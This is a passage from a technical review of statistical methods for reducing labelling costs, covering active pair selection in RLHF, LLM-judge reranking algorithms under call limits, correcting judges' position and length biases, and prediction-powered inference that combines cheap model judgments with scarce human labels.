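A simulator, rather than people, supplied the labels in these experiments. It used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human preferences, to score both responses in each pair. It then converted the two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew the label at random with that probability. To evaluate the results, the same simulator compared the trained model's responses with the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

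The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn this simulator's preferences from few labels. The simulator is much larger than the nine-billion-parameter models that learned from it, which makes the task harder and more realistic. But if the simulator has a flaw, such as rating confident wrong answers too highly, a model that exploits the flaw will also do better in the evaluation. Evaluating the models with people, or at least a different reward model, would help detect this.

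Simulated labels also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and have independent errors, whereas real judges get tired, favour one position or misread long answers. Active selection could make judges' errors more common by choosing pairs that are hard to judge. If people were right 75% of the time on random pairs but only 65% on the selected ones, the margin would fall from 0.25 to 0.15. By the inverse-square rule, each selected pair would then need about 2.8 times as many labels for the same reliability, which could reduce a tenfold saving in labels to roughly fourfold.

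Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets systematically leaned in particular directions, so more labels would not remove them. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

No published study seems to have replicated the tenfold result with human labels. Repeating both sides of the comparison would take about 220,000 labels, or $385,000 at $1.75 each. A more useful test for most companies would be two online runs of 20,000 labels each, one with selected pairs and one with random pairs, followed by a human evaluation. This would measure the gain from selection alone, and the labels would cost $70,000.

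### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected with their method would match a billion collected offline. They fit each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b differ between methods, and extend the curves. The largest offline run used 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000.

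The result is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230.

The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers found that the performance curves appeared to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. The tenfold gain was measured, at least for simulated labels, but the thousandfold gain is a guess about what would happen far outside the data.

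### Double Thompson sampling with a fixed model

That earlier study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), gives clearer evidence about pair selection because only the reward model learned from the labels. The language model, a small one called Gemini Nano, stayed the same and wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt. In the evaluation, the system wrote 100 responses and returned the one with the highest estimated reward.

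The study compared choosing pairs at random with three active rules for choosing them. *Boltzmann exploration* favours responses with high estimated rewards but does not account for uncertainty. *Infomax* chooses the pair whose predicted result varies most across an ensemble of ten reward estimates. *Double Thompson sampling* draws one of the ten estimates at random and selects the response with the highest score under that estimate, then draws again to select a second response.

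Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax used labels on responses that were already clearly poor. Double Thompson sampling avoids most of those because it only sends the judge responses that at least one estimate ranks first.

The 2026 method nevertheless uses the infomax rule. The rule works better there, possibly because the language model improves during collection, so fewer of the 16 candidates are poor responses.

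Labels in the 2024 study also came from a simulator, which gave the same answer twice about 62% of the time on average. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time would agree about as often. The researchers attribute most of the noise to differences between people, because they think one person would rarely give different answers to the same question. But people often did in the repeat test described in the fourth section.

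### Near-ties, moderate gaps or large gaps

A more mathematical approach starts from *optimal design*, the branch of statistics that plans informative experiments. It describes each response by a list of features, such as the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If z is the difference between two responses' features, a label adds

p(1 − p)zzᵀ

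to the Fisher information about the weights. D-optimal design, described in the fifth section, can then choose the pairs.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues plan which pairs to compare before collecting any labels. Suppose 999 of 1,000 available pairs differ only in tone, all in the same way, and the last pair differs only in accuracy. Random selection would pick the accuracy pair about once in every thousand questions, while a D-optimal plan would use it for half of them. With d features, an optimal plan never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions, which is 55 for ten features, however large the pool. Because the plan is fixed in advance, many judges can work at the same time, but it can't be adjusted as labels come in.

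Researchers agree less about how large the difference in reward between two responses should be. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply Fisher information to the last layer of a reward model and recommend moderate differences, along with broad coverage of the features. In a simple case where the reward depends on one feature with an unknown weight, the most informative pair is one that the better response wins about 92% of the time. A label from such a pair carries about seven times as much information about the weight as one from a pair with a 62% win rate. A larger difference in the feature makes its effect easier to see, until the result becomes too predictable. On a leaderboard, even matches are the most informative because each score is separate. Shen and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling significantly more efficient.

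Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead favour *near-ties*. They want the reward model to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a pool, so it is wasteful to keep measuring a gap whose sign is already clear. Their greedy rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

width of the confidence interval on either side − size of the estimated reward gap.

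Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all with a reward gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. A standard rule that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps measuring every pair until it has resolved the hardest one. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 1,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, the standard rule needs 100,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving is largest when few pairs are nearly tied.

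In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of responses with a large predicted gap in reward. They report results comparable to or better than those of static methods, with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Large gaps make sense for training the language model directly because fewer labels favour the worse response. If two responses differ by 0.2 in reward, 45% of labels will favour the worse one, compared with 5% if they differ by 3.

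These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the methods have different goals. Near-ties matter for classifying every pair correctly, but a language model loses little if it writes the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses. Pairs with large gaps give clear examples of what to imitate and avoid, but add little to a reward model that already predicts them. Zhao and Jun leave open how improvements in the reward model affect the language model trained with it.

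A buyer may also be able to choose who labels each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes models that give each annotator a *rationality* parameter, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. For near-ties, doubling this parameter makes a label about four times as informative. An expert with twice the rationality who charges three times as much could therefore be the cheaper choice on difficult pairs, but poor value on pairs that anyone can judge.

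### Exploring during training

Online training can also steer the language model toward unfamiliar responses. Many methods use *optimism*, which assumes that responses of uncertain quality are as good as the data allow. The model then generates these responses, and new preference labels test the assumption.

Choosing responses because their rewards are uncertain can waste comparisons. Li and Yan (2025) give an example in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* with three possible responses, where A has a reward of 1 and B and C both have 0. One existing method measures its uncertainty about B and C relative to A. Because both are uncertain, it keeps generating B and C for the judge to compare with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with A.

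Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the method can stay stuck for about ½exp(R/β) rounds, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With R = 1 and β = 0.02, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. This is a worst case with three responses and doesn't predict how long a real language model would be stuck, but it shows that exploring uncertain responses is not enough unless the judge compares them with the right alternatives. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the latest model with one from the previous version, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay, though only for a finite set of responses without prompts.

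Labels also provide little information about the size of large reward differences. If one response is 10 reward units better than another, a label on the pair carries only about 0.00005 units of Fisher information about the size of the gap. The number of labels required for guarantees that depend on estimating such gaps can therefore grow exponentially with the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to polynomial growth. The improvement should matter most for questions with objectively correct answers, where preferences are very lopsided.

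In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) draw a plausible reward function at random, which avoids the difficult calculations that optimism often requires. They train a policy for that function and use optimal design to choose a batch of comparisons, which judges can answer in parallel.

Exploration has helped less in practice than the theory might suggest. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for responses that differ from those in past comparisons. After three rounds, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus had a win rate of 74.1% on prompts like those in training, compared with 72.5% for ordinary online DPO. On a more general set of prompts, the win rates were 92.8% and 91.2%. If each round uses the same number of labels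 and progress within a round is steady, the bonus saves roughly 10–16% of the labels.

A reward model again supplied these preferences, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on programming problems, where the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. The model trained with their method solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems on the first attempt, compared with 14.5% with online DPO. This result does not depend on a reward model standing in for a person, but labels are also cheapest when programs can be tested automatically.

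### When random pairs do just as well

Several active methods have failed to beat random selection. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested one called APLP, which favours pairs with large estimated reward gaps. It worked well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that once the reward estimates become accurate, APLP mostly chooses pairs that the model already gets right.

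ActiveDPO chooses which pairs to label based on how each label would change the language model's weights. In each round, the model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. ActiveDPO then selects the 50 pairs whose effects on the weights differ most from those of earlier labels. With the same number of labels, it produced higher average rewards than random selection on three models and two datasets. A reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the results. Its developers expect the differences between methods to shrink on larger models and noisier data.

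Lin and colleagues also found that the best training data depends on the model. They trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different texts, then trained each on the same three sets of preferences. One set produced the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Labels chosen for the current model may therefore be less useful for its successor, which would reduce the long-term value of active selection.

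*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest negative result on active selection. It compares random pairs with a method that first chooses the prompts on which the language model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gaps. Across four models, three kinds of task and several automatic judges, active selection did not consistently improve win rates, and it made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

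Active selection did help in one respect, by sometimes preserving a model's general abilities. Training Gemma-2B on harmlessness with random pairs badly damaged these abilities in some runs. With one judge, its average accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 percentage points with random pairs but barely changed with selected ones. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and no model above seven billion parameters, so they haven't shown that active selection never helps. The method they tested also has no ensemble to measure uncertainty about rewards, unlike the two Google methods. But they used online collection for both methods they compared, whereas the tenfold saving reported in 2026 is relative to offline training.

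| Study | Baseline | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline training on random pairs | Over 90% fewer labels, from online learning and selection together |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random pairs, fixed language model | About 90% fewer labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Static selection | Up to 83% fewer labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Online DPO | Win rate 1.6 points higher |
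| Lin and colleagues | Online DPO on random pairs | Higher rewards with the same number of labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Online DPO on random pairs | No consistent gain in win rate |

The 2024 experiment did isolate selection and still found a tenfold saving, but it used a fixed language model and 100 candidates per prompt. Two random candidates are both among the ten best less than 1% of the time, so random pairs rarely help the reward model distinguish between the best responses. As the language model improves, so do its random responses, and the judge compares good responses more often. Online training may thus provide much of the benefit of active selection without any selection. If so, a developer with a limited label budget should move to online collection first, and then test whether choosing pairs saves enough on labels to cover the cost of the extra computation.

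## Ranking with language model judges under a call limit

Search systems usually rank documents in two stages. A fast keyword method such as BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the query, picks perhaps 100 candidates from millions. A slower, more accurate method then *reranks* those candidates. An LLM judge can do the reranking, but the system can call it only a limited number of times while a user waits.

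### Pairwise ranking prompting

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) used *pairwise ranking prompting* (PRP) to rank passages in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*. They gave a model the query and two passages and asked which passage was more relevant. The model answered "Passage A" or "Passage B", and a sorting algorithm chose the next pair.

An alternative to comparing pairs is to show the model all the documents at once and ask it to rank them. Models of the time often left documents out, repeated them, refused the task or gave a different ranking when the same documents were shuffled. When models compared pairs, only about 0.02% of their answers had the wrong format.

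Qin and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the passages swapped, and called a tie if the answers conflicted. For 100 documents, the number of calls depends heavily on the algorithm:

| Method | Comparisons | Calls, asking both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Ten passes of bubble sort | up to 945 | up to 1,890 |
| Merge sort, full order | up to 573 | up to 1,146 |
| Heapsort, top ten only | about 240 | about 480 |
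| Knockout tournament, top ten only | up to 163 | up to 326 |

The last row uses the formula n + (k − 1)⌈log₂ n⌉ from *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020). The formula assumes that the judge's answers never contradict each other.

The usual measure of quality is *NDCG@10*. Human assessors grade each document's relevance, and each of the top ten results contributes its grade divided by log₂(position + 1). The first result's grade counts in full, the second's at 63% and the tenth's at 29%. The score is the total divided by the highest total any order could reach, so it ranges from 0 to 100%.

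Comparing every pair worked little or no better than sorting with fewer comparisons. Qin and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, an open 20-billion-parameter model, on a standard set of web queries. It scored 72.4 when comparing every pair, 71.9 with heapsort and 72.7 with ten passes of bubble sort. BM25 alone scored 50.6.

### Why the best algorithm depends on the hardware

Textbooks evaluate sorting algorithms by how many comparisons they make. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) instead counts inferences, or runs of the model, because one run can sometimes handle several comparisons and some comparisons need no run.

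In timings on an A100 graphics processor, heapsort with a small model took about 0.12 seconds per comparison, or 25 seconds for a typical query. Comparing all 4,950 pairs one after another would take about ten minutes. The sorting program's own work takes a negligible fraction of the time.

*Caching* means storing each answer and reusing it. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, caching does not change the ranking. It helps bubble sort because the algorithm passes through the list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order, and many of the same pairs come up again on the next pass. Caching cut bubble sort's inferences by 46% on average, but it still usually needed more than heapsort.

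*Batching* means processing several comparisons in one inference. Heapsort can't do this because each comparison depends on the result of the one before. Quicksort can, because it compares every other document with a single *pivot*, and these comparisons don't depend on each other. It then splits the list into documents above and below the pivot and repeats the process on each part. With two comparisons per batch, quicksort needed about 44% fewer inferences than heapsort, and with batches of up to 128 it needed about 13 inferences per query.

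Fewer inferences did not always save time, though. At a batch size of two, quicksort averaged 27.6 seconds over six collections of queries, slightly longer than heapsort's 25.0. At a batch size of 128, quicksort took 4.6 seconds. Wisznia and colleagues describe the two algorithms' rankings as similar in quality, but the version of quicksort they timed had an average NDCG@10 of 43.5, compared with 47.0 for heapsort. Batching also saves no money on a commercial model priced by the token, because the model still processes every pair.

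Each call can also include more than two documents. *BlitzRank* (2026) derives all k(k − 1)/2 pairwise results from a call that orders k documents, so ordering ten documents gives 45 results. But the model has to process ten documents instead of two, and ordering them is harder, so 200 of these calls are not equivalent to 200 pairwise calls.

### Mohajer's tournament for the top ten

Sorting algorithms assume a consistent order, but LLM judges' preferences sometimes run in circles. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* therefore tests algorithms built for noisy answers. The best of them comes from Mohajer, Suh and Elmahdy (2017), in *Active Learning for Top-K Rank Aggregation from Noisy Comparisons*. For the top ten of 100 documents, it works like this:

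1. Split the documents into ten groups of ten.
2. Run a knockout tournament in each group. This takes nine comparisons per group, or 90 in total.
3. Arrange the ten winners in a *heap*, a tree in which each document has beaten the ones directly below it, so the best is at the top.
4. Move the top document to the results. Find the best remaining document in its group, add that one to the heap, and repeat until there are ten results.

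The last step gives good documents that lose within their group another chance to enter the heap. If the two best documents overall share a group, the second-best loses to the best but can enter as soon as the best one leaves.

Mohajer and colleagues' guarantee assumes each match can be repeated until its result is reliable. The 2026 study plays each match only once, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the support for the method comes from its measured results. The table shows average NDCG@10 on two sets of web queries, with the three-billion-parameter model Flan-T5-XL as the judge. The sorting column gives the best result from bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort in each case.

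| Call limit | Sorting, both orders | Tournament, both orders | Sorting, random order | Tournament, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 55.9 | 61.4 |
| 200 | 56.4 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 67.7 |
| 300 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| 500 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 68.7 | 68.0 |

"Both orders" means two calls per pair, and "random order" means one call with the documents in random positions.

Each pair takes two calls, so with 100 calls the tournament can play only 50 of its first 90 matches. It scores far below BM25's 49.3 because it has no sensible list to return yet. At 300 calls, the tournament scores 66.1, compared with 56.4 for the best sorting method. At 500 calls, heapsort is slightly ahead of the tournament.

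Much of the lead at 300 calls comes from interrupting the sorting algorithms halfway. Heapsort scores 23.0 at that point because it hasn't yet extracted its best documents. Someone who knew the limit in advance could sort only the first 40 or 50 candidates and finish within it. That would be a harder baseline to beat, but the study doesn't include it.

The tournament's advantage also shrinks as the list of results gets longer. With random order, bubble sort overtook the tournament at 350 calls when the goal was the top 50, but never did so within 500 calls when the goal was the top ten.

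### Results on more collections

The same researchers ran each method to completion on seven collections of queries, covering topics such as COVID-19 research, news and scientific claims. With Flan-T5-XL, the tournament with random order averaged 56.8 after 232 calls. The sorting methods, which presented each pair to the model in both orders, averaged 56.8 for quicksort, 59.0 for heapsort and 60.4 for bubble sort. BM25 averaged 49.0, so the tournament achieved about two-thirds of bubble sort's improvement over BM25 with a quarter of its 941 calls.

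Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from two collections. On Touché, a collection of arguments on controversial questions, bubble sort scored 42.8 and the tournament 27.2. The original BM25 order scored 44.2, higher than both. Ten passes of bubble sort change that order less than a tournament does, which helps when the order is good. On SciFact, bubble sort led by 8.5 points. On the other five collections, the two methods differed by about 0.2 points on average.

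The study probably overstates how many calls the tournament saves over heapsort. It reports 1,409 calls for heapsort, but in Wisznia and colleagues' tests, heapsort reached the same scores on the two sets of web queries with about 240 comparisons, or 480 calls if each pair takes two. The 1,409 calls probably include sorting all 100 documents, although only the top ten count. The tournament saves about half the calls compared with a heapsort that stops at ten, and when both use random order, heapsort catches up by 300 calls.

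Most of the benefit disappears with a weak judge. With Flan-T5-Large, a quarter of the size, the tournament with random order averaged 50.2, barely above BM25, while bubble sort reached 56.1. With the more recent Qwen3-4B, the tournament scored 68.2 on the web queries alone, compared with 69.9 for the best sorting method. These models are all small, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would do.

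### Position bias and two remedies

Swapping the order of the two documents made Flan-T5-XL reverse its preference in 20.6% of 1.2 million pairs. The rate was almost the same whether BM25 had ranked the documents within five places of each other (22.6%) or more than 20 places apart (20.4%).

One remedy for position bias is to ask the judge about each pair twice, swapping the order of the documents. Conflicting answers show that the judge's choice depended on position, but this takes two calls per pair and requires a rule for handling conflicts. Qin and colleagues give each document half a win. The rule in the 2026 study counts a conflict as a loss for whichever document the algorithm named first, so for about a fifth of pairs the result again depends on order.

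The other remedy is to ask once, in random order. Let a be the chance that the judge prefers document A when it comes first, and b the chance when it comes second. With random order, A wins with probability

(a + b)/2,

and the same reasoning gives document B a probability of 1 − (a + b)/2. Neither document gains from being A or B, so the bias cancels on average, although it still affects each individual answer.

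Asking about each pair once, in random order, also covers twice as many pairs for the same number of calls. The tournament reached its best score, 68.0, by 250 calls this way, but needed 450 calls to reach 67.0 when it asked about each pair in both orders. The researchers don't have a theoretical explanation, but the calculation in the third section suggests that this happens because one answer on each of two questions usually gives more information than two answers on the same question.

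### What random order costs on close pairs

Cancelling position bias does not recover the information lost to it. If position added ten percentage points to a document's chances in one order and subtracted them in the other, the average would stay the same. But a judge that strongly favours the first position will choose it almost regardless of quality, so its answers carry little information about which document is better.

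We can calculate how large the loss can be by adding a position term κ to the Bradley–Terry model. The term is added to the score gap when A is in the favoured position and subtracted when it isn't. Suppose we compare two models across many prompts, and a judge without position bias would prefer A's response 56% of the time. By the rule in the third section, a test with 90% power needs 731 judgments.

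| Position term κ | A preferred in favoured position | A preferred in other position | Average | Judgments, order ignored | Judgments, order taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 56% | 56% | 731 | 731 |
| 1 | 78% | 32% | 54.7% | 1,170 | 920 |
| 2.4 | 93% | 10% | 51.8% | 7,700 | 2,400 |

The bias shrinks the margin from 0.06 to 0.047 or 0.018, and the number of judgments needed grows as the inverse square of the margin. The last column assumes that A comes first in exactly half the judgments and that the analysis treats the two halves separately or fits κ along with the scores. This removes the noise that comes from position alone. The only extra work is recording the order each time.

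In *Ask the Right Comparison*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated an extreme κ of 2.4 for a real judge, DeepSeek-chat, which favoured the second answer. Their estimates were 0.85 for GPT-4o-mini, which also favoured the second answer, and 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which favoured the first. A correction tuned on one judge could therefore make another judge's results worse.

### Judges that reward longer answers

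Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for long ones, because an answer is equally long in either position. This second kind of bias is the main subject of *Ask the Right Comparison*, the first version of the paper that supplied the top-k rule in the fourth section, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*

Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer had six statements, some true and some false, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to some of the answers, regardless of quality. The goal was to find the five answers with no false statements. In a separate test on pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini always chose the answer with such clauses, although it penalised answers padded with obvious filler.

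Their model extends Bradley–Terry with two terms:

P(judge prefers the first answer) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ).

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is its length, c is how much the judge rewards length and κ is the position term. A prior keeps c and κ close to zero unless the judge's choices are evidence of bias. Without the c term, a long answer's estimated quality is too high by about cx, and more comparisons make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

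Xu and colleagues had five cheaper judges compare every pair in both orders, which took 870 comparisons for each set. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit found 62% of the true top five on average, and the extended model found 90%. (The revised version reports 61% and 85%.) Asking in both orders and taking a majority left the figure at 61%. Eight stronger judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five answers with or without the correction, though some of them judged only one to three sets.

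To choose the next pair, the method multiplies p(1 − p)Vᵢⱼ, the D-optimal score from the fifth section, by a factor that is largest when it is unclear whether the two answers belong in the top five. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and 120 comparisons, choosing pairs this way found 82% of the top five, compared with 61% when taking the pairs in turn. Without the bias terms, it found only 51%, compared with 50%.

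The advantage over other active methods is less certain. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues fixed the judge's answer to each question in advance. When they instead drew a fresh random answer each time, their rule still did better at most budgets than taking the pairs in turn, but it was no longer significantly better than Thompson sampling or LUCB, two standard methods for finding the top k.

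A bigger risk of correcting for length is that longer outputs are sometimes better. On one set of news summaries, people rated longer summaries higher, and with the correction the ranking found only 43% of the best ones, down from 52%. The judge's answers alone can't show whether its preference for longer outputs is a mistake, so anyone using the correction first needs some trusted comparisons, for example from people.

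At July 2026 prices, GPT-4o-mini with the correction found about 90% of the top five for 1.4 cents per set, while GPT-5.1 found 93% for 28 cents and all of them for 42 cents. Someone ranking one set of answers should pay the 42 cents, because the saving is so small. For a service that ranks a million sets a day, the saving is over $400,000 a day.

### Picking the best of several generated answers

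The items in that experiment were generated answers, so the same model applies to the sixteen candidates from the first section. The position and length terms matter at least as much for these candidates, since answers from one language model may differ more in length and style than in accuracy.

Generated answers don't come with a BM25 order, so bubble sort loses the advantage it had on Touché. To find a single winner, the natural method is a knockout, which takes 15 comparisons, or 30 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the number of comparisons needed to find an approximately best item grows only in proportion to the number of items, even when some pairs are harder to compare than others.

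That result relies on repeating matches. Without repeats, a judge that is right 75% of the time would pick the best of the sixteen answers only 32% of the time. However, repeats help only if the judge's errors are independent. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts when asked again, even at a setting that makes its output more random, so repeating a match would reproduce most of its mistakes.

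Extra calls are therefore more useful when they vary the question, for example by swapping the order of the two outputs or using a second model. If a second model is used, each judge needs its own bias terms in the analysis. Xu and colleagues found that pooling two judges under one set of bias terms made the results worse. When the model's software exposes the probabilities of "A" and "B", a single call also shows how close the decision was, which would otherwise take many repeated calls to estimate.

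Comparing each answer with more opponents also helps, and for short answers there is little reason to limit calls. Comparing all 120 pairs in both orders takes 240 calls. At about 300 tokens per comparison, that costs just over one cent with GPT-4o-mini, and the calls can all run at once because none depends on another. With two 5,000-token reports in each call, the 240 calls would cost about $3 in input tokens with GPT-5.1. A knockout would cost under 40 cents, a difference that would matter to a developer who ranks reports for every user request.

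## Combining cheap model judgments with scarce human ones

A developer can buy hundreds of LLM judgments for the price of one human comparison. But if the LLM judge is biased, the extra judgments only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong value.

Suppose people prefer model A's responses to model B's 48% of the time. A writes longer responses, and the judge favours length. When a person would choose A, the judge agrees 85% of the time, but when a person would choose B, it agrees only 70% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the win rate that such a judge reports:

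πq₁ + (1 − π)(1 − q₀),

where π is the share of people who prefer A, and q₁ and q₀ are the two agreement rates. Here it comes to 0.48 × 0.85 + 0.52 × 0.30, or 56.4%.

After 1,000 model judgments, the 95% interval for A's win rate runs from about 53.3% to 59.5%. After 100,000, it runs from 56.1% to 56.7%. This looks like conclusive evidence for A, even though people slightly prefer B.

This judge agrees with people on 77% of pairs, so a good agreement rate doesn't guarantee accurate scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, about the rate between LLM judges and experts on MT-Bench, the error could be as large as 15 percentage points. The judge's ranking of two models is then guaranteed to be correct only if their true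 scores differ by more than 30 points.

A judge that is weaker than the models it evaluates can reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. A model that gets those questions right plus another 5% of the set has a true score of 85%, but it scores 95% against the key because it differs from the key only on the extra 5%. A better model, with the same 80% right plus another 10%, differs from the key on 10% and scores 90%, and a perfect model would score 80%.

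### Estimating the error from a few human labels

A tester can correct the judge's win rate by asking people to compare a random sample of the same pairs. Suppose people prefer A on 250 of 500 pairs (50.0%), and the judge prefers A on 288 of them (57.6%). The judge overstates A's win rate by 7.6 percentage points on this sample. Subtracting 7.6 points from the judge's 56.4% win rate for A on 100,000 pairs gives a corrected estimate of 48.8%.

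Using the human labels alone would have given an estimate of 50.0%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge favoured A more often on these 500 pairs than on the rest, which suggests the sample happened to favour A. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*.

With 500 human labels and no judge, the 95% interval is about ±4.4 points. The correction narrows it to ±4.1, and giving the judge's answers a weight of 0.56 instead of 1 narrows it further to ±3.6. When judge answers are plentiful, the best weight is the covariance between the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. With that weight, the interval from 500 human labels is as narrow as about 720 would give without the judge.

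All these intervals include 50%, so the tester still can't say which model people prefer. But the false certainty has gone.

### Prediction-powered ranking

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, extend this correction from one pair to a whole ranking. Their method has four steps:

1. An LLM judge compares responses on a large set of pairs, and people compare responses on a small random part of it.
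2. The method estimates each model's average win rate against the others from the judge's answers, then corrects it with the human labels.
3. It calculates a region that should contain the true win rates of all the models together, for example with 95% probability.
4. It counts one model as better than another only if it has the higher win rate everywhere in that region.

Each model then gets a *rank set*, the range of positions it could hold. Rank sets resemble Arena's rank spreads, but they come with a guarantee that, with at least the chosen probability, all the models' true positions lie inside their rank sets simultaneously.

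The guarantee holds however bad the judge is, because the human labels reveal its errors. A bad judge only makes the rank sets wider. The guarantee requires the human labels to be a random sample from the same mix of prompts, and it is exact only as the number of human labels becomes very large.

The method is also conservative because it covers every model at once. With 12 models and 95% confidence, it separates two models only if their win rates differ by at least about 4.6 standard errors. Testing the 66 pairs directly, with a standard correction for multiple tests, would require a difference of about 3.4 standard errors, so the rank sets are probably wider than they need to be.

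Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 models, using 6,336 Chatbot Arena comparisons at a time and revealing the human vote on only 990 of them, or 15 per pair of models. The true ranking is unknown, so they compared the results with rank sets built from all 6,336 human votes. When GPT-4 was the only judge, the most likely position was different for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. With the correction, it was different for three. (This comparison somewhat favours the corrected version, because its 990 human votes are also part of the reference.)

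Correcting the judgments of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus also gave rank sets with a better balance of narrowness and accuracy than using the 990 human votes alone, but correcting those of the weaker GPT-3.5 did not.

### Why the judge saves at most half the human labels

A random sample of human labels already gives an unbiased estimate, so all a corrected judge can add is precision. Dorner and colleagues calculate how much. If ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

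1 / (1 − ρ²),

even if its answers are free and unlimited. In other words, it saves at most a share ρ² of the human labels. For verdicts with two possible values and randomly sampled labels, they prove that no unbiased method can do better without a model of how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.

Their main result is that if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, then ρ² is at most one half. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the human labels.

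For example, suppose a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers. In the best case, the judge rejects every bad answer and an equal number of good ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the judge. In worse cases, the judge doesn't help at all. A judge that ignored the answers and approved 90% of them at random would be unbiased and would agree with people 82% of the time, but its judgments would have no correlation with theirs.

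The limit of two can fail in several ways:

- The judge may be better than the model. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half the model's error rate could make each label worth up to four.
- Judging may be much easier than doing the task, or there may be enough data to train a specialised judge.
- The tester may sample some kinds of prompt more heavily than others. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, dividing the prompts into groups rarely took the gain past two for leading models.

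A judge that reports probabilities instead of verdicts gives more information, but a similar limit applies to it.

The theorem's condition also fails in most close contests between two models, because each model wins about half the time and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The formula with ρ still applies. If people and the judge both split evenly between the models and agree on a share A of the pairs, ρ is 2A − 1.

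| Agreement with a single human label | Human labels saved, at most | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 10% | 111 |
| 75% | 25% | 133 |
| 82% | 41% | 169 |
| 85% | 49% | 196 |
| 90% | 64% | 278 |

At 66% agreement, GDPval's automated grader would save only a tenth of the expert labels. Because experts disagree with each other, even a perfect grader would agree with an individual expert only 82% of the time, by the first section's estimate, and would save only about two-fifths of the labels.

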